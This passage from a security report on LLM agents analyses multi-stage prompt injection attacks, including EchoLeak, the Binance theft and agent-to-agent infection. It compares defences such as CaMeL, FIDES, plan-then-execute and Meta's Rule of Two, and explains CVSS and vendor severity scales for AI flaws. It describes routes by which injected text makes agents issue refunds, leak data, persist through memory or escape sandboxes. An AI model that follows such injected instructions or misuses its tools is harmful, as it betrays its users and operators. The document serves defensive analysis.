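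Attacks with at least four stages accounted for none of the 3 cases in 2023, 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in the last period. The authors selected prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so the trend is better evidence of what attackers can do than of what a typical attack looks like. No case went through more than five stages, and only two used command and control that worked entirely through prompts.

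The number of stages in an attack doesn't reliably indicate its severity. In October 2024, a demonstration against Claude's computer-use feature got malware running on the machine in three stages, while an attack on Slack's AI assistant took four stages to steal messages from private channels. Once attackers can run a program, they can use ordinary malware to keep their access and send new commands, so they don't need the model for later stages.

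### Routes that skip or reverse the layers

Three of the 36 attacks involved no jailbreak. One of them hid text on a web page to change what ChatGPT's search tool told the user. The true number of attacks without a jailbreak is probably higher, because the privilege escalation entry for EchoLeak is Copilot's automatic mixing of outside email with internal documents. Copilot was designed to do this and did not have to break a safety rule.

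Brodt and colleagues accept that initial access may be enough if the model would take the same action under normal conditions. The planted product review in the shop is an example. Issuing refunds is the assistant's job, and this request is wrong only because of who made it, so refusal training gives the assistant no reason to decline.

An attacker with a disclosed credential can move from the second layer to the third without running any code through the model. Suppose the shop's coding agent reads a log that contains the key for deploying software and then copies the log into a public bug report. The attacker can use the key from their own computer to put a program on the shop's server. The sandbox around the agent would not prevent this, because the attacker's program never runs inside it.

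Code execution can also come first. An attacker who exploited a calculator like LangChain's could run a program that reads the customer table directly, without persuading the model to reveal it. In NVIDIA's test of Codex, a malicious library already running on the computer changed the agent's instructions and thereby controlled the model's output.

Blocking one route to a harm may achieve little if others stay open. Matsuoka looks for "cut sets", combinations of controls that close every route and include no unnecessary control. An attacker could steal the shop's orders by at least three routes: an order lookup with shop-wide rights, a leaked database password, and a program running on the production server. Limiting the lookup to the logged-in customer's orders closes only the first, so the shop also has to keep the password out of the model's reach and run generated code where it cannot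 contact the database.

Attacks can also spread between agents. Suppose each infected email assistant infects, on average, 0.5 other email assistants and 0.6 coding agents, and each infected coding agent infects 0.5 other coding agents and 0.6 email assistants. Neither kind of agent could sustain the infection alone, but with both present, each infected agent produces 1.1 new infections, so the attack grows. In Matsuoka's example, which uses different numbers, the growth factor is 1.092, and isolating the agents and removing persistent text reduces it to 0.381. These figures come from calculations rather than observed attacks. Matsuoka found no public case up to August 2026 of the full scenario he describes, in which hidden instructions lie dormant in many agents and later trigger destruction across all of them.

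### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. An AI tool was one step in the attack, which took months and otherwise relied on conventional methods. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) gives the sequence from the company's own report:

- In June, an engineer who worked on the wallet systems went looking for an AI coding tool and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a program that installs software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers knew the engineer's role and the names of colleagues.
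- In September, a fake recruiter approached a different engineer and set a coding assignment as part of a job interview. The assignment installed malware on the engineer's work computer.
- On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' computers. One belonged to the engineer they had targeted in June, and it held a token that allowed its owner to deploy containers.
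- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to deploy a container and run a malicious script. This gave them access to the service that signs transactions from Binance's wallets.

This sequence alternates between code execution and data disclosure. Malware gave the attackers control of a computer, through which they obtained credentials that let them run another program on a more valuable system. After the June breach, Binance could reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers would still know who worked on the wallets.

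Binance has not explained how the attackers misused the AI tool. They may have injected instructions into something it read. But they already controlled an employee's computer, so they may have used the tool as that employee. In that case, a defence against untrusted documents would not have helped.

According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, security executive Ori Segal notes that the other steps needed no language model, including the infected installer, the fake recruiter, reused credentials and overly broad deployment permissions. Restricting those permissions looks like the most useful intervention. If deploying a container near the signing service had required a second person's approval, control of these engineers' computers might not have been enough.

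The attackers also had many chances. Binance says it stopped 57 other attacks in 2026 that it suspects were linked to North Korea, and that many of them used similar tactics (The Block, *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool*, 2026).

### The arithmetic of combined barriers

Developers often respond to such risks by adding more barriers. How much this helps depends on whether the barriers fail on the same attacks. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be the events that an attack gets past the first, second and third barrier. The probability that it gets past all three is

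$$P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\times P(C\mid A,B)$$

where $P(B\mid A)$ is the probability of passing the second barrier for attacks that have already passed the first.

Suppose an attack must pass three barriers, which fail 10%, 5% and 2% of the time in tests. If the failures are independent, the probability that an attack passes all three is $0.10\times0.05\times0.02=0.0001$, or 1 in 10,000. If every attack that passes the first barrier also passes the second, the probability is $0.10\times1\times0.02=0.002$, or 1 in 500. That is 20 times as high, because the second barrier stops no attacks that the first one missed.

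The 5% in the second case must come from a different set of attacks, because a barrier that lets through everything the first one missed would fail on at least 10% of the attacks the first one faced. This could easily happen if developers tested the second barrier on a public collection of old attacks and then faced new ones. If all three rates come from the same attacks, the first two barriers can fail together on at most 5% of them, so at most 1 attack in 1,000 gets through when the third barrier fails independently. If all three barriers' failures overlap as much as possible, 1 in 50 gets through.

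Two checks that use the same model are likely to fail on the same attacks. The shop might ask the model that requested a refund to review the request for signs of manipulation. The review has a different prompt, but it uses the same weights and reads the same text from the attacker, so whatever misled the model the first time may well mislead it again.

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) provide some evidence of this in *CapLite*. They tested defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while exposed to injected text meant to redirect them. They used 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. In one defence, Progent, the agent's own model writes a policy listing the tool calls the agent may make, and ordinary code enforces it.

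Attacks got past these policies on 14 of the 15 models. In the Qwen3 family, the success rate rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest. The larger models also followed injected instructions more often when they had no defence, and the policies they wrote did not make up for this. The two weaknesses grew together, but the averages do not prove that the same attacks defeated both the model and its policy.

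Brodt and colleagues point out that even when several models must agree before an action, they can still share mistakes, especially if they learned from similar data. A second barrier is more valuable when it works by different means. For example, if code compares the refund card with the purchase card, a persuasive message from the customer cannot make it accept another number.

### Separating the planner from the reader

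Some designs assume that an attacker will fool the model and limit what the attacker can do next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict version of this principle: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

Plan-then-execute is the simplest version that still lets the agent use what it reads. The model chooses its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and the application blocks any others. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then email a fixed address. Malicious text in a calendar invitation cannot add a step or change the address, but it can still change the email's content, because the model writes the message after reading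 the calendar.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, keeps untrusted text, which an attacker may have written, away from the model that chooses the actions. This privileged model plans and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. When the quarantined model finds, say, an email address, ordinary code stores it in a variable, and the privileged model can refer to the variable without seeing its contents.

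This protects the plan but not the values in it. If the plan is to send a form to the address in a message, whoever wrote the message chooses the address. Brodt and colleagues also describe attacks on planned agents in which injected text takes effect only in a later turn.

Xu and colleagues measured the drawbacks of several such designs. The table gives averages over the 15 models and includes only attacks that needed a tool call to succeed.

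| Defence | How it works | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model calls tools freely | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | The model writes a policy of permitted calls | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | The model plans its tool calls before it reads any results | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | The model writes a planned sequence and a checklist of arguments | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
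| CaMeL | The model writes a program, and an interpreter tracks the source of each value | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | Code permits only targets that the user named | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

IPIGuard is the design closest to plain plan-then-execute. It prevented about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but agents using it completed about a third fewer ordinary tasks.

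CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own design, also fixes every action that changes something before the agent reads any tool results. It then checks that each recipient, amount, object or destination matches a value in the user's request. If a user asks to send a file to whoever organised a meeting, the address appears only in the calendar, so CapLite asks for confirmation. In the tests, these confirmation requests were left unanswered and the tasks counted as failures, but such cases made up only about a tenth of all failures. More often, the small models left a necessary action out of the plan.

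No attacks succeeded against CapLite, but this result excludes a goal that only required the agent to include a sentence in its answer, which CapLite is not designed to prevent. Attacks can also fail because the agent does very little. With DRIFT, no attacks succeeded on four of the models, but each of those models completed fewer than 10% of its tasks under attack.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, closes the gap in how the dual LLM pattern handles values. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and records where every value came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy.

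Suppose a shop employee asks the assistant to send a damage claim to the address in the courier's latest email. The privileged model might write:

```text
email   = read_latest_email(sender = "courier")
address = quarantined_model("Find the claims address", email)
send_email(to = address, attachment = claim_form)
```

If the email contains an attacker's address, the quarantined model might return it, but the interpreter has recorded that `address` came from an outside email. The policy for `send_email` could allow a claim form to go only to an address the employee typed or one in the shop's supplier list. Any other address would then stop the program or require approval. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which the recipient's address stays marked as untrusted because a model extracted it from an email, while the injected text cannot alter the subject or body.

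CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot change the program, and that the origin of each value is checked against the policy before a tool acts on it. The protection depends on how good the policies are. If the shop's policy allowed any address that looked like a courier's, an attacker could register one. Untrusted text can also still make a summary false, since a false summary may not violate any policy.

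In Xu and colleagues' tests, only 20 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, 17 of them on a single model. But agents using CaMeL completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without a defence, and used more than three times as many tokens. On 8 of the 15 models, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program. On one of these, Granite 4.2 8B, 68% did.

Tests on small models may exaggerate this performance loss, because small models write unreliable code. In the Gemma 4 family, the share of runs that produced no working program fell from 22.9% on the smallest model to 3.3% on the largest. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's performance loss on AgentDojo as comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as leading models get better at programming and planning. That seems plausible for current frontier models, which write far better code than any model in Xu and colleagues'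 test, but some of the loss comes from the design. A program written in advance works poorly for a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because the right actions depend on text the planner is not allowed to read.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports results for 17 tasks in which agents operated a graphical interface. With CaMeL, the agents read about 1.6 times as many tokens as without a defence and wrote about 35 times as many, but the total charge was only $5.40.

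Coding agents are harder to protect in this way because they often act through free-form shell commands. A command can combine many operations in one line, whereas an email tool has separate fields for the recipient and the text. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified defence based on CaMeL's principle. The defence checked each command against a policy derived only from the user's request, but it left the attack success rate almost unchanged. A version of Progent for shell commands cut the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The full CaMeL system might do better, but its guarantee depends on tools with well-defined arguments.

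### Information-flow labels

Information-flow control applies the same idea to everything an agent reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that gives each piece of data a confidentiality label for who may read it and an integrity label for whether it comes from a trusted source. Ordinary code updates the labels and checks them before each consequential action, so the protection does not depend on the model detecting an attack.

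When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. Suppose the customer and the support staff may read an order, while the support staff and the buyers may read a supplier contract. If $R$ is the set of permitted readers, a reply based on both documents has

$$R_{\text{reply}}=R_{\text{order}}\cap R_{\text{contract}}$$

which leaves only the support staff. The application can show them the reply but must not send it to the customer. Integrity works in a similar way. If a model reads one untrusted product review along with trusted instructions, its output counts as untrusted, and a policy can forbid an untrusted request for a refund.

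This rule, applied simply, would soon stop an assistant from doing anything useful, because almost every task involves some outside text. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data in variables, as in the dual LLM pattern, so that the data does not affect the label of the whole conversation. If the planner needs information from the hidden text, a quarantined model can answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An attacker may still cause a wrong answer, but cannot use a yes-or-no answer to pass the planner a new instruction or a bank account number.

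With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo. With the policies off, its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3% compared with a basic agent. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when using GPT-4o and 16% more when using o1, an early reasoning model. The gain makes sense if the same policies apply to both agents, because a basic agent would then have to stop before its next important action after reading a single outside email. On the 17 tasks with a graphical interface, however, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that FIDES cost $76.07, about 14 times as much as CaMeL.

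The guarantee covers data that the agent copies into an action, but not everything an observer could infer from which action the agent takes. If an assistant emails the complaints department only when a customer's medical note mentions an allergy, even a blank email reveals something about the note.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines such indirect influence and a second gap, memory. An agent might save text from a confidential document on Monday and use it in a report on Thursday. If the application did not store the text's confidentiality label with it, the report looks safe. Cai and colleagues built 400 scenarios to test whether a system can trace data from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. FIDES had an F1 score of 0.522, and their own tool, NeuroTaint, had 0.928. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, with a maximum of 1.

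This comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES. Cai and colleagues designed the scenarios around the kinds of influence their tool looks for, and NeuroTaint examines records after the agent has acted, whereas FIDES is meant to block the action. They report that FIDES misses a scenario in which a poisoned search result makes the agent send data to the wrong place. But under the rule Costa and colleagues describe, an agent with that search result in its context could not take any consequential action. The baseline in the test apparently tracked known paths between tools instead of applying that rule. The point about memory is stronger, and the fix is to save the labels with the data.

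Costa and colleagues also assume that the user, the models and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. If an attacker uses an employee's account, as may have happened at Binance, FIDES would give the attacker's instructions the highest integrity label.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers who cannot rebuild their application around labels can still limit what they combine. Meta's "Rule of Two", from October 2025, says that an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session:

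- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft but covers more, because its third property includes changing things as well as sending data out. So it applies to a planted review that triggers a refund, even if no data leaves the shop.

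The rule offers an informal guarantee that if developers actually remove one of the three properties, attacks that depend on all three cannot succeed, whatever the model does. How much usefulness the application loses depends on which property they remove, so no single benchmark figure describes the loss. A shop's public chat assistant always processes untrusted input, and if it can also see orders and issue refunds, it has all three properties. The shop would have to check each refund reliably outside the model or send it to an employee, who may approve it without looking closely.

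Two properties can still be enough to cause harm. An agent that reads web pages and submits forms could flood a public tip line with false reports, even if it has no access to private data. An agent that reads strangers' documents alongside a company's accounts could give its user a false figure to act on, even if it can't send or change anything.

Sessions also have to be isolated from each other. A developer might let an assistant read product reviews in one session and issue refunds in another, so that neither session has all three properties. If both sessions share a long-term memory, an instruction in a review can be saved during the first session and followed in the second, when the assistant can issue refunds.

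## How the severity of each failure is scored

An operator who learns of several flaws has to decide which to repair first. Most operators start from a published score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, bases the main score on features of the flaw that stay the same over time and wherever the software runs. Analysts assume a reasonable worst case when they assign this score.

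### The CVSS 3.1 base formula

The base score has eight inputs. Four describe how easy the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what rights the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a victim has to do something. Three describe the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, scope, records whether the damage crosses a security boundary into something a different authority controls.

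The analyst chooses a verbal value for each input, such as "low" or "high", and FIRST's tables convert most of these to numbers. The ease of the attack, or exploitability, is

$$E = 8.22 \times \mathrm{AV} \times \mathrm{AC} \times \mathrm{PR} \times \mathrm{UI}$$

$E$ is about 3.89 for an attack that works over a network (attack vector, 0.85), is easy to carry out (attack complexity, 0.77), and needs no login (privileges required, 0.85) and no click (user interaction, 0.85).

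The three effects each count as 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. They combine into one number:

$$\mathrm{ISS} = 1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)$$

If the damage stays within one security scope, the impact is $6.42 \times \mathrm{ISS}$. The base score is the impact plus $E$, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If the impact is zero, the score is zero however easy the attack is. The table shows this calculation for four effects of an easy network attack, each with an example from the online shop.

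| Effect | Example | ISS | Impact | Impact + E | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A customer gets the assistant to write an insulting poem | 0 | 0 | – | 0.0 |
| Limited effect on integrity | A planted review adds false advice to another customer's chat | 0.22 | 1.41 | 5.30 | 5.3 |
| Full loss of confidentiality | A stranger reads every order | 0.56 | 3.60 | 7.48 | 7.5 |
| Full loss of all three | A stranger's program controls the shop's server | 0.915 | 5.87 | 9.76 | 9.8 |

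FIRST calls scores from 0.1 to 3.9 low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 or more critical.

These scores rise with depth, although the formula doesn't take depth as an input. It gives the three effects equal weight, so a failure that only lets an attacker take the shop's assistant offline scores 7.5, the same as one that lets an attacker read every order.

The gap between the first two rows is also larger than it looks, because the 3.89 points for ease count in full once an analyst accepts that a flaw has any effect. FIRST defines integrity as the trustworthiness and veracity of information, which covers false advice to another customer. An analyst might stretch the definition to cover any text that breaks the shop's rules, which would raise the insulting poem's score from 0 to 5.3.

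The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which scores published flaws, would probably not rate the poem. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* says that NVD does not assess flaws that have no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, and that such flaws should not have CVE entries. The same reasoning excludes a bypass that gives a stranger help with a biological weapon, because the possible harm, though enormous, is not to a computer system or its data. FIRST also places threats to life, the number of customers and financial losses outside the scope of CVSS.

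### Where the formula came from

The constants look arbitrary because the formula's designers fitted them to expert judgement. In 2014 and 2015, the CVSS maintainers labelled real vulnerabilities by severity, and mathematicians they had hired then looked for an equation that reproduced the labels. The specification does not explain why one term in the version of the formula for scope changes has an exponent of 15.

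Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, checked how well the base scores match the opinions of the system's maintainers. Twelve of the maintainers' experts compared 66 combinations of inputs, which together describe 90% of the vulnerabilities in the National Vulnerability Database. The researchers merged the answers by a voting method, then found the set of scores closest to the official ones that fully agreed with the merged answers. The official scores differed from that set by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

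The formula therefore represents its maintainers' views well, though a difference of a tenth or two of a point means little. But the experts compared abstract combinations of inputs, not records of the harm attacks had caused, so the study cannot establish that a flaw rated 9.8 does more harm in practice than one rated 7.5.

### Adjusting the score to one installation

The base score of 9.8 for LangChain's calculator applies to the library itself, not to any particular installation. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the software has whatever configuration the attack requires, so a student's laptop and a public website get the same score. Someone who runs the software can replace the inputs to the score with values for their own installation. FIRST calls the result the environmental score and recommends using it, although vendors usually publish only the base score.

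Suppose the shop runs the vulnerable calculator in a fresh sandbox without a network, secrets or customer data, and only logged-in customers can use it. An attacker can waste some computing time but can't reach anything else. With a low effect on availability, no other effects and a login requirement, $E$ falls to 2.84 and the impact to 1.41. The score falls from 9.8 to 4.3, even though the faulty line of code is the same.

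The adjustment can also raise a score. An operator can mark confidentiality as especially important if its loss would probably be catastrophic for the organisation or people associated with it. This multiplies the value for a full loss of confidentiality, 0.56, by 1.5. A disclosure flaw with a base score of 7.5 would then score 9.3 in a hospital that made this choice. If the same flaw exposed only a list of opening hours, the operator could halve the 0.56 instead, giving a score of 5.7.

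A published score can also be high because the vendor has disclosed little about the flaw. NVD's analysts assume the worst when a vendor withholds details, and they give a flaw with no details at all a score of 10.0.

### EchoLeak's two scores

EchoLeak, the flaw that let an outsider's email extract company data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, has two official base scores, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from NVD. The full record in the GCVE vulnerability database includes both vectors, the short strings that list each assessor's inputs.

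The assessors agree on six of the eight inputs. Both describe an easy network attack that needs no login and no action by the victim, with a high effect on confidentiality and none on availability. They disagree about scope and integrity. NVD chose an unchanged scope and no effect on integrity, which is the 7.5 case in the earlier table. Microsoft chose a changed scope and a low effect on integrity, so

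$$\mathrm{ISS}=1-(0.44\times0.78\times1)=0.6568$$

When the scope changes, the formula for the impact is different:

$$\mathrm{Impact}=7.52(\mathrm{ISS}-0.029)-3.25(\mathrm{ISS}-0.02)^{15}\approx4.72$$

The formula then multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08, giving $1.08\times(4.72+3.89)\approx9.29$, which rounds up to 9.3. Both published scores are therefore arithmetically correct. The table shows how much each of the two disagreements contributes.

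| | No effect on integrity | Low effect on integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Scope unchanged | 7.5 (NVD) | 8.2 |
| Scope changed | 8.6 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Scope matters more than integrity here. Under FIRST's rules, a database that serves only one application belongs to that application's scope, even if it has its own access controls. The mailboxes, files and Teams chats that Copilot reads also serve people who never use Copilot, which supports Microsoft's choice. One could argue against it that the mailboxes, files and chats all belong to Microsoft 365 and that Copilot had permission to read them for the employee.

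The record does not include NVD's reasons. In *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software as of 07/28/2022* (2022), NVD rejected another vendor's claim of a changed scope because the vendor had not identified the boundary that the attack crossed. NVD may have reasoned similarly about EchoLeak. The record also does not explain Microsoft's low integrity rating, which presumably reflects the email's influence on Copilot's reply.

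Microsoft has not always scored Copilot flaws the same way. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a later disclosure flaw with the same base inputs and 9.3 score that Microsoft gave EchoLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) lists another, in Copilot's business chat, with the inputs that NVD chose for EchoLeak and a score of 7.5. Without more technical detail, an outsider can't tell whether the business chat flaw was milder or whether another analyst would have rated it 9.3.

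Microsoft and NVD both scored EchoLeak as requiring no user interaction, which is also debatable. FIRST counts user interaction as required if a separate user, or a process that the user started, must take part. EchoLeak worked only after the employee had asked Copilot a question. If asking the question counts, Microsoft's score falls to 8.2 and NVD's to 6.5. The assessors probably ignored it because asking questions is the normal way to use Copilot, and an attacker could wait for one.

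Microsoft's vector also records that no exploit code was available and that an official fix existed, which reduces its 9.3 to a "temporal" score of 8.1. None of these scores is the probability of an attack. A separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. In November 2026 its estimate for EchoLeak was about 7%, compared with about 0.5% in STAR Labs' listing for CVE-2025-59252, which has the same CVSS score. The 7% is hard to take literally, because Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers in 2025, so no customer can still be running the old version.

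### CVSS 4.0 and OWASP's scoring project

CVSS 4.0, which FIRST published in 2023, replaces the single choice about scope with two sets of ratings. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, analysts rate the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability once for the vulnerable system and again for other systems that the attack reaches afterwards. For EchoLeak, an analyst could rate the influence on Copilot's reply separately from the loss of data from the mailbox. Two analysts could still disagree about which system the mailbox belongs to, but readers could see the disagreement in the individual ratings.

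User interaction can now be scored as none, passive or active. Passive interaction covers things people do without noticing any danger, so it describes a routine question to Copilot better than either of the old values did.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification now bases the score on the most severe case unless somebody supplies information about real threats or the particular installation. Threat information can then only confirm or lower the score.

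FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes supplemental metrics for safety, whether an attacker can automate the attack, how well the system recovers, and how much an attacker would gain from a single attack. All four would be useful for an LLM application. For example, an email attack that runs unattended against thousands of mailboxes is worse than one that needs a week's work on each. But these metrics do not change the score, so a company that sorts its flaws by score will ignore them.

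OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System project, or AIVSS, combines a CVSS score with an assessment of properties of the agent that contains the flaw, such as its autonomy, tools and memory. The combined score could distinguish a vulnerable library in a simple calculator from the same library in an agent that works unsupervised with a company's cloud account. It helps much less with a jailbroken chatbot that has no tools, because any serious harm depends on what a person does with the text.

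### Three vendor scales

Companies that build AI products have written their own scales, partly because CVSS fits these flaws poorly. Microsoft's is the most explicit about who is harmed. In the November 2024 version, a prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user without any interaction from the victim. If the victim has to click on something, the rating falls one level, to important. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles.

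EchoLeak is critical on this scale, whichever CVSS score is right. Microsoft also rates the business chat flaw with a CVSS score of 7.5 as critical.

Microsoft's classification is inconsistent about false content. Microsoft rates an attack as critical if the attacker poisons the training data of a model that shows its output directly to other users, but treats it as a content issue if the attacker gets the same false statement to the same users through prompt injection. In the shop, a customer who receives a scam telephone number loses the same money either way. Poisoning is arguably worse because it can affect every user until somebody retrains the model, but a planted review on a popular product page can also reach many customers.

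Microsoft's original severity scale for AI vulnerabilities, set out in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), assigned a higher severity to a manipulated response if other users saw it directly or if it affected decisions about them. A response that only the attacker saw was out of scope.

Google publishes reward amounts rather than severity ratings. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports a top reward of $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini or Search. Data theft from the same products earns up to $15,000. Google pays nothing for jailbreaks, which it regards as content issues, but encourages people to report them through the products.

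The higher reward for harmful actions applies only to the flagship products. In the next tier, which includes Google's AI Studio, both kinds of attack earn up to $15,000. Rewards are also an imperfect guide to severity, because a company may pay more to attract researchers to a product it is worried about.

Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as they stood in March 2025, give more detail on how the company estimated harm. They based the reward on impact and probability. Impact included privacy violations, financial loss, other harm to users and the number of users at risk, most of which the CVSS base score leaves out. Probability included the likelihood that the victim would discover the attack, so a theft that was hard to notice could count for more than an obvious one.

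Mozilla's bounty programme for generative AI, 0DIN, rates whole categories of flaw. In May 2026, it rated "interpreter jailbreak" as medium. This category covers getting a model to write and run malicious code or use tools beyond its permissions, possibly escaping the sandbox. 0DIN rates disclosure of a model's weights as severe, its highest rating.

| Failure | Microsoft | Google | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
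| Forbidden text in the attacker's own session | Separate content assessment | No reward | Low to high, as prompt injection |
| Disclosure of the system prompt | Not in scope | Under the earlier rules, eligible only if it contained sensitive information | Low |
| Theft of another user's data | Critical without a click, important with one | Up to $15,000 | Low to high, as prompt injection |
| Unauthorised action on another user's account | Critical without a click, important with one | Up to $20,000 | Medium, if the model misuses its tools |
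| Theft of confidential model weights | Critical | Eligible | Severe |

0DIN gives interpreter jailbreaks a medium rating, but a single rating cannot be right for the whole category. Medium is hard to justify for the worst cases. A program that escapes its sandbox and takes full control of the host over a network, without a login or any action by a user, would score 10.0 under CVSS 3.1. The category also includes programs that never leave a well-designed sandbox and may do no damage.

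The high ratings for stolen weights reflect the developer's interests. 0DIN mentions the lost competitive advantage and that a thief could study the model for weaknesses. The public also has an interest in preventing such thefts, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without its classifiers, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

Microsoft's AI scale has no row for ordinary code execution because the company's older software classification already covers many such flaws. All three scales are rules for sorting incoming reports, and each company has other rules for reports that fall outside them, so none of the scales ranks everything that can go wrong in an LLM application.

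### Why most vendors do not accept jailbreak reports

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these vendors, 36% had no public channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Of the eleven vendors that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted reports about them.

Vendors whose policies never mention AI may still accept AI flaws under their general terms, so more than three of the 264 might act on a report. The maker of the programming tool Cursor, for example, had patched a code execution flaw that began with a prompt injection, although its policy didn't mention such attacks.

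Vendors' policies were much more consistent about the results of attacks than about the techniques. Every policy that mentioned data access or authorisation failures accepted reports of them, while 10 of the 14 mentions of prompt injection were favourable. A company that accepts reports of stolen customer data has no particular reason to treat them differently if the attacker emailed a chatbot instead of using SQL.

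The vendors gave several reasons for excluding jailbreaks and other content problems:

- The effect stays in the user's own session, according to Google, and Amazon saw no clear effect on an application's security.
- The result is hard to verify. Meta noted that some cases cannot be reproduced consistently.
- There may be nothing to patch. Google wrote that full mitigation might be infeasible, and OpenAI argued that model safety problems are not separate flaws that it can fix directly.

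Only the first reason concerns severity. The others are good reasons not to run a bounty programme on the usual terms, because a company cannot sensibly pay for every new wording that produces the same kind of answer. But a problem that is impossible to patch can still be very harmful. A programme can also limit itself to the bypasses that matter most, as Anthropic's payments for universal jailbreaks show.

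The first reason is true of the software but doesn't account for people who never use it, such as the recipient of a fraudulent email or a classmate shown in a fake sexual image. A scale that covers only the attacker, other users and the vendor leaves out these victims.

Piao and colleagues compare the model to a spell-checker, which nobody expects to stop improving the grammar of abusive letters. The comparison favours the vendors and is persuasive when the model adds as little as a spell-checker would, but less so when the attacker could not have produced the text alone. Google's earlier rules partly tested for this by excluding harmful answers that were already available online. However, they also excluded jailbreaks in one's own session, so even a new and dangerous answer obtained that way did not qualify.

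The study also compared the policies with 320 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The entries involved 47 of the vendors and ran up to the end of 2024. Piao and colleagues conclude that most public incidents concern content safety, while the policies concentrate on technical flaws. In their own figures, content safety accounts for a large share of the incidents, but less than half. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% and misinformation 15%, for a total of 41%. Another passage gives 47% for toxic content and false or misleading information.

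The database depends heavily on news reports, which mostly cover incidents that everybody can understand. A chatbot's racist remark is more newsworthy than a leaked access key, which a company may fix without telling anyone. The data also end before agents with broad permissions became common. Even so, only about 5% of the vendors accepted reports about content safety, so many of the harms that became public could not be reported through the usual process. Piao and colleagues recommend separate reporting channels and more data for outside researchers, but they don't ask vendors to treat all these harms as vulnerabilities.

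### Frequency and severity in OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP's 2026 Top 10 combines how common a problem is, how severe it is and how much it worries practitioners into a single order. Readers can easily mistake this for a ranking of severity, even though a rare problem can be far more severe than a common one.

OWASP's leaders asked practitioners to vote and, for the first time, compared the vote with records of what had gone wrong. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* puts the number of incidents analysed at 7,714, while OWASP's own page for the list refers only to thousands. According to the project's co-chair, Steve Wilson, quoted by ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The smaller number therefore better describes the evidence behind the ranking.

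The vote still determines three-quarters of each risk's position, and the records determine the other quarter, because OWASP's leaders worried that one unusual year of data could override practitioners' experience. The records can therefore move a risk noticeably only if they differ a great deal from the vote.

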